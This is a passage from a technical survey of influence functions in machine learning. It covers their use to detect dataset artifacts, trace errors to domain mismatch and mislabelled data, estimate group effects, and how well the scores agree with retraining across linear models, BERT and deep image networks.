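| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Saliency map on the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most users who saw only the training reviews gave up early. Film reviews are long, and readers can't tell from the text alone which word made a review influential. This result suggests that a list of influential examples is not enough to explain a prediction.

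The advantage of the highlighted training reviews over the saliency map is less certain. Each kind of explanation had only nine trials, and people using the highlighted reviews also spent more time and tried more inputs. All the planted artifacts were single words, which favours methods that highlight words. With an abstract artifact like overlap, the methods might have ranked differently. The study also used relative influence from BERT's last layer, so it does not directly test the scores that Han and colleagues computed.

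Bacha and George later applied training-feature attribution to photographs. As in the user study, the researchers planted the artifact themselves. They fine-tuned an image classifier on a data set with an artificial patch that served as a shortcut, then examined a misclassified test image without the patch. A saliency map of the test image could not show the problem, but the training images with the highest gradient cosine similarity to it showed sheep together with the patch. When they put the patch in more of the training images, the method gave the patch's pixels more importance.

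### Training a model to ignore an artifact

Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, tried to use influence scores as a training signal to stop a model from relying on an artifact once it has been found. They reason that two training examples with the same label should influence a third example about equally, even if only one of them shares the third's artifact. If the one that shares it has more influence, they take this as a sign that the model relies on the artifact.

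Influence tuning measures this for one training example at a time, called the probe. It needs two small groups of other examples with the probe's label. Group A shares the probe's artifact and group B does not. The extra loss is the squared difference between their average influence on the probe:

**J = (average influence of A − average influence of B)²**

Han and Tsvetkov alternate between ordinary training and steps that reduce J. They define influence as gradient cosine similarity. Computing this score doesn't require a Hessian, but reducing J still requires second derivatives because J contains gradients.

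They tested influence tuning on two artificial problems. In TextLen, BERT has to tell short sentences from long ones, but each sentence starts with the word "Positive" or "Negative", which matches the label 90 percent of the time in training and 50 percent in the test. In MSGS, a grammatical feature determines the label, and the position of certain words matches it in 99.7 percent of the training examples but only two thirds of the test examples. They compared influence tuning with adversarial training, which penalizes a model if a second classifier can detect the artifact in its internal representation. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs.

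| Training method | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the artifact | 85.0% | – |

On TextLen, the average difference in influence between the two groups fell from 0.093 with ordinary training to 0.035 with influence tuning, compared with 0.019 for a model trained without the artifact. Influence tuning improved both the influence scores and the test accuracy, although a gap with that model remained.

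Embedding tuning is a version of influence tuning that computes influence only from the last-layer parameters for the correct label. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to these parameters is (p − 1)·h, where p is the probability of the correct label and h is the vector that BERT produces for the text. Cosine similarity divides each gradient by its length, which cancels the factor containing p, so the cosine similarity of two gradients equals that of their vectors h. Embedding tuning thus trains the model to represent examples with the same label similarly, whether or not they share the artifact. Since it did best on TextLen and almost as well as influence tuning on MSGS, much of the benefit of influence tuning may come from making these representations similar.

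The method also requires information about which training examples contain the artifact. Han and Tsvetkov tried providing this for only part of the data and report that 5 to 20 percent was enough to outperform the other methods. With 5 percent, however, influence tuning reached 78.2 percent on TextLen and 81.7 percent on MSGS, both slightly below adversarial training with full information. These averages also exclude runs that failed to fit the training data. Han and Tsvetkov did not test influence tuning on MNLI or HANS, so it is unknown whether it would have removed the reliance on overlap that motivated the work. The next section describes FastIF's corrections on HANS, which used a different method.

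### Artifact detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has also identified artifacts in NLI without influence scores. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) counts how often pairs of neighbouring words occur with each label, and uses the logarithm of the count so that very frequent but uninformative phrases don't dominate the ranking. In SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, negations ranked highest for contradiction. These statistics don't require a trained model, so they can't show whether a model uses the artifacts.

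In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) address both this problem and the need to guess the artifact. They have a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. They keep the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then have a language model rewrite inputs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measure how the classifier's prediction shifts.

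This procedure selected ten patterns from MNLI, including three forms of lexical overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was very strongly associated with contradiction. The edits also confirm, more directly than the quadratic test, that BERT trained on MNLI uses lexical overlap.

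UNMASK can only find patterns that can be written as a simple rule about the text, and rewriting a sentence to remove one pattern may change something else. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 rewritten pairs by hand and found that 94 kept their correct label. Han and colleagues asked whether the model used a known feature for a given input. Editing the input is still the stronger test of this, because it measures how the prediction responds to the feature itself. Unlike edits, influential training examples show where in the data the model could have learned the feature.

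Sindlinger and colleagues could directly examine how reliably influence functions do this, because only one model in each pair they trained had seen the feature. They limited the analysis to test sentences that only the model trained on the full data got right. To isolate the feature, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct one.

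The results varied widely by grammatical construction, even within the model trained on the most text. For sentences with "there is" or "there are" and a quantifier, such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30 percent in that model, though it was clearly higher in models trained on less text. A keyword search found training sentences with reflexive pronouns every time. Many of the highly ranked sentences without a reflexive pronoun were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself".

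For reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, ranking by the correct sentence alone did not work well enough, and the contrast with an incorrect sentence was essential. Han and colleagues ranked training pairs by their influence on a single input, without such a contrast. A user who can write the contrasting sentence has already decided which feature to investigate, so the user still has to guess the artifact beforehand.

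*Concept Influence* (2026) argues that influence on a specific example depends too much on the syntax of the prompt. It replaces the test gradient with the gradient of a concept's activation inside the model, then ranks training examples by their effect on that concept. The user must define the concept in advance as a direction in the model's internal representation.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) instead examines when during training a model learned a spurious correlation. It divides training into ten stages and estimates how each one affected the final model's performance. Its experiments use photographs of faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender, and online comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups. A developer can use these estimates to identify which part of training to change, but someone must still search that stage's data for the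 examples responsible.

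## Tracing errors to domain mismatch and wrong labels

A developer who knows that a classifier makes a certain mistake can use influence scores to look for the cause in its training data. The procedure has six steps:

1. Pick an input that the model got wrong and compute its loss for the correct label.
2. Rank the training examples by influence score and read the most negative ones, which are the most harmful.
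3. Look for something they share, such as a source, a rare feature or doubtful labels.
4. Change the data by correcting labels, removing examples or collecting more of a kind that is scarce.
5. Train the model again.
6. Test it on errors of the same kind that played no part in the first three steps.

The last step matters because every prediction has harmful training examples, even in flawless data. Removing the most harmful ones will often improve the one prediction the developer started from, even if nothing was wrong with them.

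For step 4, Koh and Liang show how to estimate, without retraining, the effect of altering a training example. The estimated drop in test loss is the score of the altered version minus the score of the original, divided by n. The alteration can be large, such as a corrected label.

### Children in the hospital data

Koh and Liang tried the first three steps on a case of domain mismatch, where the training data differ in distribution from the data the model is used on. They trained a logistic regression model to predict whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features for each patient, such as age, length of stay and test results.

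The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 3 readmitted children out of 4. The retrained model wrongly predicted readmission for many children in the test set.

They first read the model's coefficients, a common practice, but this failed because 14 features had a larger coefficient than the variable that marks a patient as a child. A coefficient measures how far a feature shifts the prediction for a patient who has it. It doesn't show whether the model learned that shift from four patients or four thousand, so the child variable's coefficient didn't look unusual.

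Koh and Liang then picked one misclassified child at random and scored every training patient's influence on that prediction. The four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital were very harmful to the prediction, and the fourth was very helpful.

A simplified model shows where such extreme scores come from. Suppose that only the coefficient of the "child" variable can change, and that there is no penalty on large coefficients. The best fit gives every child a readmission probability of 75 percent. The loss gradient is then −0.25 for each child who returned, 0.75 for the one who did not, and zero for every adult. Only the four children contribute to the curvature, which is 4 · 0.75 · 0.25 / n, or 0.75/n. The misclassified test child did not return, so its gradient is also 0.75. The scores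 are

**returned: 0.75 · (−0.25) / (0.75/n) = −0.25n**

**did not return: 0.75 · 0.75 / (0.75/n) = 0.75n**

Removing one of the three should therefore lower the test child's loss by 0.25, a very large effect for one patient in 20,000. The inverse Hessian is large here because the adults' losses don't depend on this coefficient. In the real model, adults share other features with the test child, so their scores are small instead of zero.

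To find out which feature made the four children so influential, Koh and Liang differentiated their scores with respect to the training features x:

**g_testᵀ H⁻¹ (∂g_i/∂x)**

This derivative gives one number per feature. The "child" variable contributed significantly to the size of the scores. Koh and Liang used the same derivative to alter photographs in their attack on the dog-and-fish network, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues later used a version of it to highlight words in training examples.

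This case illustrates the method clearly but is an easy test of it. Koh and Liang planted the fault themselves, so they knew what to look for, and they report influence scores for only one error. They do not report putting the 20 children back to see whether the errors disappeared. The model was a logistic regression, for which the theory holds, not a neural network. Counting the training patients by age would also have exposed the problem, but a developer would have to think of doing that, and influence scores can suggest it.

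The scores also can't establish that there is a mismatch. If three in four diabetic children really did return to hospital, the same four patients would rank highest, with the same scores. The developer learns that the model's predictions for children depend on four patients, but needs other data to determine whether those four are typical.

### Adding up the scores of a group

The three readmitted children caused the error together, and most real mismatches also involve a group of records, such as all those from one hospital, laboratory batch or annotator. In 2017 Koh and Liang called the effect of a whole subpopulation an open question, because influence functions assume that the model changes very little.

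The obvious way to estimate the effect of removing a group is to add up its members' scores and divide by n. In the simplified hospital model, this predicts that removing the three readmitted children lowers the test child's loss by 0.75, little more than half of the actual drop. Only the child who was not readmitted would remain, so the model would learn a readmission probability of zero and the loss would fall from 1.39 to 0.

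The influence estimate is too small mainly because the Hessian, H, still includes the curvature of the examples being removed. With all four children in H, the estimated fall in the coefficient is 1, which lowers the predicted probability of readmission from 75 to 52 percent. Recomputing H with only the remaining child gives a fall of 4 and a probability of 5 percent, close to the true answer. Statisticians call this second estimate a one-step Newton approximation. It requires a new inverse Hessian for every group of examples removed.

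In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues compared the summed scores with the results of retraining on five data sets, including the hospital records, the dog and fish photographs and a collection of emails. For each data set they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples. They tried to make the groups difficult by choosing examples that shared a feature value, formed a cluster or all strongly influenced the same test input. All the models were logistic regressions or their multiclass equivalent.

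The summed scores ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but were often far from the true effect in size. They tended to be too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss, which are the harmful groups a developer is looking for. A likely reason for the exception is that the loss flattens out as a prediction improves and can't go below zero, which counteracts the underestimate. A developer therefore can't treat the sum as a safe lower bound on how much a repair would reduce the test loss.

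The Newton approximation came close to the retrained result on most of the data sets, with more error on the hospital records. Koh and colleagues also proved that good rankings are not guaranteed, and they constructed artificial groups for which the summed score had the wrong sign. Even for groups made of copies of one example, the underestimate can range from slight to severe, and it is worst when few similar examples remain in the training data, as with the children. They could not explain why the scores worked so much better on real data than the theory guarantees.

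They then studied groups that arise naturally, including the crowd workers who wrote the sentence pairs in MNLI. The summed scores for a worker's pairs had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of removing those pairs. The number of pairs a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. Workers who improved accuracy on some genres of text lowered it on others, so a group can help one use of a model and harm another. The model was weak, a logistic regression on averaged word vectors that chose the correct label out of three 50.4 percent of the time.

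In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) added a correction that depends on how the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole training set. The correction requires one more Hessian-vector product. In a logistic regression on MNIST digits, with half the training images removed, it improved the estimates' correlation with retraining results by over 55 percent. For groups of images from the same class, the improvement was at least 15 percent at every group size.

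These large gains do not contradict the correlations of 0.9 or better reported for plain sums, because the two studies measured different things. Koh and colleagues pooled groups whose sizes varied a hundredfold, which makes the ranking easier because a larger group usually has a larger effect. Basu, You and Feizi computed correlations separately for each group size, with groups containing up to 60 percent of the data.

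They also tested a neural network with two hidden layers. Both the plain sum and the corrected one underestimated the effect of removing a group, and neither correlated significantly with it. The good results for groups thus come from linear models, and a developer who adds up scores for a deep network is extrapolating from them. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) proposes another estimate that accounts for interactions between the members of a group, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) examines the error of the plain sum in a logistic regression and in neural networks.

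All these estimates assume the group is already known, but a developer who starts from an error has to find the group first. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) defines this task as finding the k examples whose joint removal changes a result most. Researchers usually approximate the search with greedy methods. The simplest method picks the k examples with the highest scores, and it can miss a cluster of near-copies that each score low. On artificial data, Basu, You and Feizi used their second-order estimate to find groups that scored higher than the greedy choice, but they measured the improvement with that same estimate.

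### FastIF

Finding a shared cause usually means scoring the training data for many errors, which was hardly possible for language models in 2020. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) reports that scoring the full MNLI training set for a single test input took more than two hours with a BERT model whose first nine layers were frozen, leaving 14.7 million parameters to train. The paper's method, FastIF, reduces this time in three ways.

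FastIF first uses a nearest-neighbour search to find the 1,000 or 10,000 training pairs whose final representation in the network is closest to that of the test input, and it scores only these. It also saves time by changing the settings of the stochastic recursion for s_test. The usual choice was one run with the largest batch that fits on the graphics card. Guo and colleagues found that a single example per step was enough if they ran 1,000 to 2,000 steps and averaged up to four runs. These runs are independent, so FastIF can spread them over several graphics cards. The table gives the average minutes per test input.

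| Training pairs scored | Original recursion, one card | Tuned recursion, one card | Tuned recursion, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | over 120 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The fastest setting is about 80 times as fast as the original, and the nearest-neighbour search accounts for the largest part of the speedup. But the search also loses many influential examples. When it kept 50,000 pairs, these included close to 60 percent of the pairs ranked highest by the full computation. When it kept 5,000, the share was about 20 percent. Random selection does much worse, at about 15 and 1.5 percent according to Guo and colleagues. The fastest setting keeps only 1,000 pairs, so it probably misses most of the highest-ranked ones.

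Guo and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.99 between fast and full scores. This can only cover pairs that both versions scored, so it confirms that the tuned recursion works but does not account for the pairs the search discarded. They also removed up to 100 top-ranked pairs for each of ten test inputs and retrained. Removing helpful pairs raised the loss and removing harmful ones lowered it, by similar amounts for the fast and full scores. Choosing pairs by either score generally worked better than removing them at random.

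The faster method also let them test whether influential examples help predict a model's outputs. They trained a second network to imitate the first, then trained it a little further on a single influential example. Across 20 test inputs, this generally brought its predictions closer to the first network's than training on a random example did. The examples that had this effect were helpful ones when the first network's prediction was correct and harmful ones when it was wrong.

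### Correcting an NLI model with helpful examples

Guo and colleagues used FastIF to try to fix BERT's errors on HANS, the diagnostic set for the word-overlap shortcut. They scored the influence of MNLI training pairs on 300 HANS errors and found many weakly harmful pairs and a few strongly helpful ones. In the part of HANS that tests word overlap in general, only 5 percent of the influences were helpful, but these were on average about 25 times as strong as the harmful ones. Training more on the helpful pairs therefore looked more promising than removing the harmful ones.

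Their procedure draws 10 labelled "anchor" examples from a validation portion of HANS, finds training pairs that are helpful to them, and takes one gradient step on 10 of these pairs. It repeats this ten times and tests the model on the rest of HANS. A gradient step takes less computation than retraining with more weight on those pairs, but it moves the parameters along −g, whereas reweighting would move them along −H⁻¹g.

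For comparison, Guo and colleagues took the same number of steps on harmful pairs, on random pairs and on the anchors. The helpful pairs raised average accuracy on HANS by more than 5.8 percent, about 2.5 percent more than the anchors did. Helpful pairs also worked better than random pairs, and harmful pairs made the model worse.

The method can also choose among labelled examples that the model has never seen. Choosing from new HANS examples brought a gain of more than 5.9 percent on HANS, 2.8 percent above the anchors. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool NLI models, choosing from new examples brought a gain of 2.7 percent, 1.7 percent above the anchors. Random new examples also worked reasonably well in both tests.

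A fourth experiment used Amazon reviews, with test reviews from a different distribution than the training reviews. Harmful examples again lowered accuracy, but helpful ones had little effect, even with 50 anchors per round. Training on the anchors did not help either. Guo and colleagues suspect that the anchors did not represent the test reviews well enough.

Helpful and harmful pairs had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the sign of an influence score is informative for a deep network. The method was less successful at repairing the model. With MNLI pairs, the loss improved on the part of HANS that tests general word overlap, but the accuracy did not, so the model still relied on the most basic form of the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues had removed most of the failures by training on HANS-like pairs. Guo and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times. They also did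 not include a control trained on the anchors' nearest neighbours with a matching label, which would have shown how much the influence scores added to the preselection.

The method also requires anchors, so someone must already have labelled examples of the failure. A developer who has these examples can identify the mismatch without influence scores and needs the scores only to choose a remedy.

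### Wrong labels in spam data

Mislabelled examples can be easier to find than a domain mismatch, because each one conflicts with the rest of the data. Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 Enron emails labelled as spam or not. They flipped the labels of a random 10 percent and trained a logistic regression on word counts. They then simulated a reviewer who goes through the emails in a given order and corrects every flipped label.

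The reviewer checked the emails in one of three orders: highest self-influence first, highest training loss first, or random. Over 40 repeats, with different email labels flipped each time, the self-influence order took fewer checks to repair the data than the other two. None of the orders used the test data.

The formula for logistic regression shows what self-influence adds to the loss. It is

**q_i² · (x_iᵀ H⁻¹ x_i)**

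where q_i is again the probability of the label opposite to the recorded one. The training loss is −log(1 − q_i), so it ranks emails by q_i alone. The second factor is large for emails with unusual words. A model can fit a mislabelled email by attaching the false label to a word that hardly occurs elsewhere, and the email's loss then becomes small. Suppose such an email has a q_i of 0.3 and a second factor of 10, while an ordinary but ambiguous email has a q_i of 0.5 and a second factor of 1. The loss puts the ambiguous email first, but the self-influence of the mislabelled one is 0.9, against 0.25.

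The same factor also moves correctly labelled emails with rare words up the list, so a person still has to check it. The experiment also favoured the method in that the model was again linear, the simulated reviewer never made a mistake, and the labels were flipped at random. People tend to mislabel emails that are hard to judge, and those errors conflict less with the other emails than random flips do.

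The comparison with training loss also has a weakness, because the model had already trained on the wrong labels and could have memorized them, which would lower their loss. Measuring each example's loss with a model that has not trained on it avoids this problem. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) ranks text examples by loss measured this way.

### Self-influence in neural networks

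Later studies repeated the label test on neural networks. *f-INE* (2025) trained a small network on MNIST digits with 20 percent of the labels wrong. Its method, which allows for randomness in training, found the wrong labels 3.83 percent better on average than influence functions did. It was only 0.05 percent better than TracIn, which adds up gradient products over saved copies of the model and needs no Hessian.

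Influence functions gave weaker results on harder data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped labels in MNIST and in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and listed the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified test image from each. All ten had flipped labels in MNIST, but only three did in CheXpert. Some of the other X-rays contained odd patterns or artifacts, so they may have been harmful because they were unusual.

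In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) first checked whether the ranking of training examples by self-influence in text models stayed stable when they retrained a model with a different batch size, data order and random start. For a question-answering model with 220 million parameters, 78 to 88 percent of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, depending on which layers they used. An earlier study had found at most 33 percent for influence on other examples. The ranking was less stable when they changed the model's size, with an overlap of 42 to 68 percent between the 220-million-parameter version and a 770-million-parameter one.

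They then removed the examples with the highest self-influence and retrained. The table shows their results. BLEU measures translation quality by comparing a translation with a human reference, and F1 measures an answer's word overlap with the correct answer. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Test data | All data | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl (translations from the web) | News translations | 21.4 | 30.5 | 10% |
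| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 20.6 | 23.5 | 95% |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 64.0 | 63.1 | 90% |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 80.2 | 79.7 | 98% |

In these four comparisons, filtering helped only when the test data came from a different source from the training data. Bejan and colleagues suggest that a test set from the same source contains the same systematic errors, so a model that learns them scores better. But filtering also helped slightly on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, where the training and test data came from the same source: removing 5 percent of the training comments raised accuracy from 92.61 to 93.15 percent. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Bejan and colleagues kept the best result from three choices of layers.

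The large gain on Paracrawl is also a special case, because more than 90 percent of that collection is noise and the scores came from a model trained on a different, cleaner set of translations. The model had not been trained on the sentence pairs it scored, so their self-influence measured how strongly each pair would change a good model, not how much the model already depended on it. This is useful for filtering, but it differs from the quantity measured in the spam experiment. *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, which introduced this use, reports processing 2.2 million examples an hour on a 16-core TPU, so Paracrawl's 100 million pairs would take about 45 hours.

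Bejan and colleagues also compared planted label errors with real ones. They shuffled the labels of 10 percent of Natural Questions and looked for the shuffled examples in the ranking. The top 20 percent of the ranking contained 29 percent of them, not much more than the 20 percent expected by chance, but the top 30 percent contained 94 percent. The researchers suspect that other outliers ranked above the shuffled examples.

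The test on real errors used 205 examples from the same data that experts had checked. When the examples were ranked by self-influence, none of those with a wrong label was in the top 20 percent, and most were in the middle or near the bottom. The sample is small, but it suggests that planted random errors, like those in the spam experiment, are a poor guide to how well self-influence finds the mistakes that annotators make.

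Useful and faulty examples are mixed at every level of the ranking, so Bejan and colleagues tried an alternative to deleting the top-ranked examples. They divided the training data into 10 or 25 groups by self-influence, and during training an algorithm chose which group to draw from based on how much the model had just learned from each. This reached 31.4 BLEU on Paracrawl, about one point more than filtering. On Natural Questions, where filtering had hurt performance, it raised F1 slightly, from 64.0 to 64.3. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) applies a similar idea to pre-training text, using self-influence to weight each example in a batch.

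## Checking influence scores against retraining

A developer who deletes a harmful training example, or a user who accepts six sentence pairs as the reason for a prediction, assumes that the prediction would have been different without them. Researchers check this assumption by removing training examples, retraining the model and comparing the measured change in test loss with the change predicted from the scores. Agreement ranges from almost perfect for logistic regression to none for some deep networks. Researchers disagree about whether the poor results are due to a fault in the scores or in the check.

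### Setting up the check

The measured agreement depends partly on the choice of test input. An input with a high loss usually has a large gradient, so removing a training example changes the loss on that input by a larger, more easily measured amount. Koh and Liang used such an input, a misclassified digit. A user is just as likely to ask about a confident, correct prediction, for which the changes are smallest.

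Retraining once for every training example takes too long, so researchers often remove only the 40 to 500 examples with the highest scores. These are the examples a user would see, but checking only them can't reveal an example that had a large effect and received a low score. Drawing examples at random avoids this problem, but a random example usually has almost no effect on a given prediction, and random variation in training can easily hide that effect.

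After removing a training example, researchers can retrain the network from scratch (a cold start) or continue training from its existing parameters (a warm start). A warm start takes far less computation and keeps the network close to the one they want to explain, but it can understate what the example contributed. If a network fits all its training examples perfectly, their gradients are zero, and training further without one of them changes nothing, even if the network needed that example to learn to classify the test input.

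Most researchers summarize the agreement as a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the predicted and measured changes come to a straight line, and a single extreme example can make it high. Spearman's compares only the two rankings, which suits a list of influential examples. Both stay the same if every score is ten times too large. To be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 percent level, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.31 with 40 training examples and about 0.45 with 20.

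### Logistic regression and a small network

Koh and Liang first ran the check on a logistic regression, for which the theory holds. They trained it on 55,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, chose a misclassified test digit, and took the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative. They then retrained the model without each image in turn, and the measured changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. Results were similar for other test digits. For a support vector machine with the smoothed hinge loss, the correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.95.

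For models of this kind, a high score is good evidence that removing the example would change the test loss by roughly the predicted amount. The dog-and-fish classifier with its frozen layers, the hospital model and the spam filter are all of this kind.

The convolutional network was a harder case. It had not converged, and its Hessian needed damping. Koh and Liang trained it on a tenth of the MNIST digits and gave it only 2,616 parameters, because they had to retrain it many times. For each of the 100 most influential images, they removed that image and trained the network for another 30,000 steps from its existing parameters. The predicted and measured changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, so the scores accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the measured changes.

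The extra steps also change the loss, but this doesn't affect the correlation if the change is about the same whichever image is missing. The result therefore supports the claim that the top-ranked images affected this network's prediction. It covers only the top-ranked images in one tiny network, so it is weak evidence about networks with thousands of times as many parameters.

### Removing a tenth of BERT's training data

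Han and colleagues could not assume the result would hold for BERT, so they ran their own check. For each test input, they removed 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples, retrained the model and measured how its confidence in the original prediction changed. They repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with the margins they report.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
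|---|---|---|
| Most helpful 10% | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Most harmful 10% | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores nearest zero, 10% | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random 10% | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

In natural language inference (NLI), removing the most helpful examples lowered confidence by almost 12 points more than removing random ones, so the scores contain information about which training examples support a prediction. The sentiment result is weaker, with a difference of just over 4 points.

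The evidence for harmful examples is also weaker. Removing them raised confidence by about 2 points in NLI, but removing examples with scores near zero raised it by 1 point, and the margins of error overlap. In sentiment analysis, removing harmful examples changed confidence very little, although removing random examples lowered it. The effects may be small because a confident prediction has little room to become more confident. This check gives little reassurance to a developer who reads the most negative scores to find the cause of an error.

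The retraining check also tests 1,000 examples together, while a reader sees only a few. Han and colleagues show six sentence pairs for the case of the manager and the secretary. If the 1,000 helpful examples contributed equally, each would account for about 0.012 points of confidence. The top few probably contribute more, but the check does not measure how much.

A change in label balance could explain part of the drop. The most helpful examples probably have the predicted label in most cases, so removing them makes that label rarer in the training data, which lowers confidence regardless of what the examples contain. If two labels have 5,000 examples each and 1,000 are removed from one, the odds of that label fall by about a fifth, which would lower a confidence of 90 percent to about 88 percent. The measured drops are larger, so label balance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Removing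 1,000 random examples with the predicted label would have been a stricter comparison.

### Deeper and wider networks

Basu and colleagues tested how far Koh and Liang's result extends. They began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers in three classes, and a network small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They chose the test flower with the highest loss, then removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time, continuing training from the existing parameters after each removal.

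Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the rank correlation between scores and retraining from 0.51 to 0.97. It adds the same curvature in every direction, which brings the loss closer to the bowl shape that the theory assumes. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse until Basu and colleagues added damping. Increasing the width of a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it was also considerably lower for a network eight layers deep than for shallow ones. Both the steepest curvature of the loss and the gap between the estimated and actual parameter changes grew with depth.

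They then repeated Koh and Liang's test on the small convolutional network. With weight decay, the scores of the top 100 training images agreed well with retraining. Agreement was much worse for 100 images around the 30th percentile, whose scores are small and similar and therefore hard to rank. Rank correlations for the top images also varied with the test digit, from 0.92 down to 0.38. A user who sees a list of influential images for one prediction doesn't know where in this range the list's correlation falls.

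For larger networks, Basu and colleagues used the 40 most influential training images for each of two test images, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. The table gives the rank correlations with retraining for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
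| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each value comes from a single test image and 40 training images, so small differences mean little and values below about 0.31 could be chance. The drop on MNIST from 0.87 for the small network to 0.22 for ResNet-50 is too large to dismiss as chance. These retraining results offer almost no support for a claim that a particular training digit was responsible for a ResNet-50 prediction.

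The CIFAR-10 results are better but less consistent. Removing weight decay raised the correlation for the highest-loss image from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet-18 but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.09 for LeNet. Basu and colleagues suspect that the correlations are better on CIFAR-10 because the networks are less oversized for that task, but they say the precise reasons are hard to establish. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, a test of ResNet-18 with several test images gave a rank correlation of only 0.11.

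### When retraining itself is noisy

The largest test used ResNet-50 and the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. Basu and colleagues picked two test images at random. For each, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time, and after each removal they continued training for two epochs, about 5 percent of the original training time. Both kinds of correlation between the influence scores and the retraining results were below 0.15.

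To see how reliable the measured changes were, they also trained the network for two more epochs without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. A single training image would need a score of about 800,000 for its removal to change the loss by 0.679. The measured effects also varied a good deal between retraining runs. With so much noise, even perfect scores could have had a low correlation with the measured changes, so the ImageNet result does not show that the scores were wrong, only that nobody had confirmed them at that scale.

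Many of the training images with the highest influence scores looked reasonable, even though retraining did not support the ranking. For a test photograph of a kit fox, the highest-scoring images included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, along with an iguana and an African elephant. A user would probably have accepted the first three as an explanation.

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) measured the noise directly on much smaller tasks. They trained convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 images, and handwritten As from Bs, using about 800. They then compared the influence of every training image between pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, the order of the training data or the batch size.

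Influence scores from one network were almost unrelated to those from another. The average rank correlation was 0.014 for digits when only the starting parameters changed and 0.066 when only the data order changed. Leave-one-out retraining was similarly inconsistent, with correlations of 0.037 and 0.046. The top tenths of two influence rankings agreed somewhat better, overlapping by 26 and 33 percent, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

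Even with the same random seed, removing an example that first appears at step 500 changes the parameters at that step, and every later step then starts from slightly different parameters. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that the difference in final loss is not the effect of that example alone, and they reject leave-one-out retraining as a gold standard.

They also averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the result with the average over 20 others. Averaging greatly increased the rank correlation for other methods, but the correlation for influence functions stayed at zero. For leave-one-out retraining, it rose from 0.05 to 0.13 on digits and stayed near zero on letters. However, the two tasks are unusually easy. The networks classified 95 to 100 percent of test images correctly, so removing one training image usually had almost no effect.

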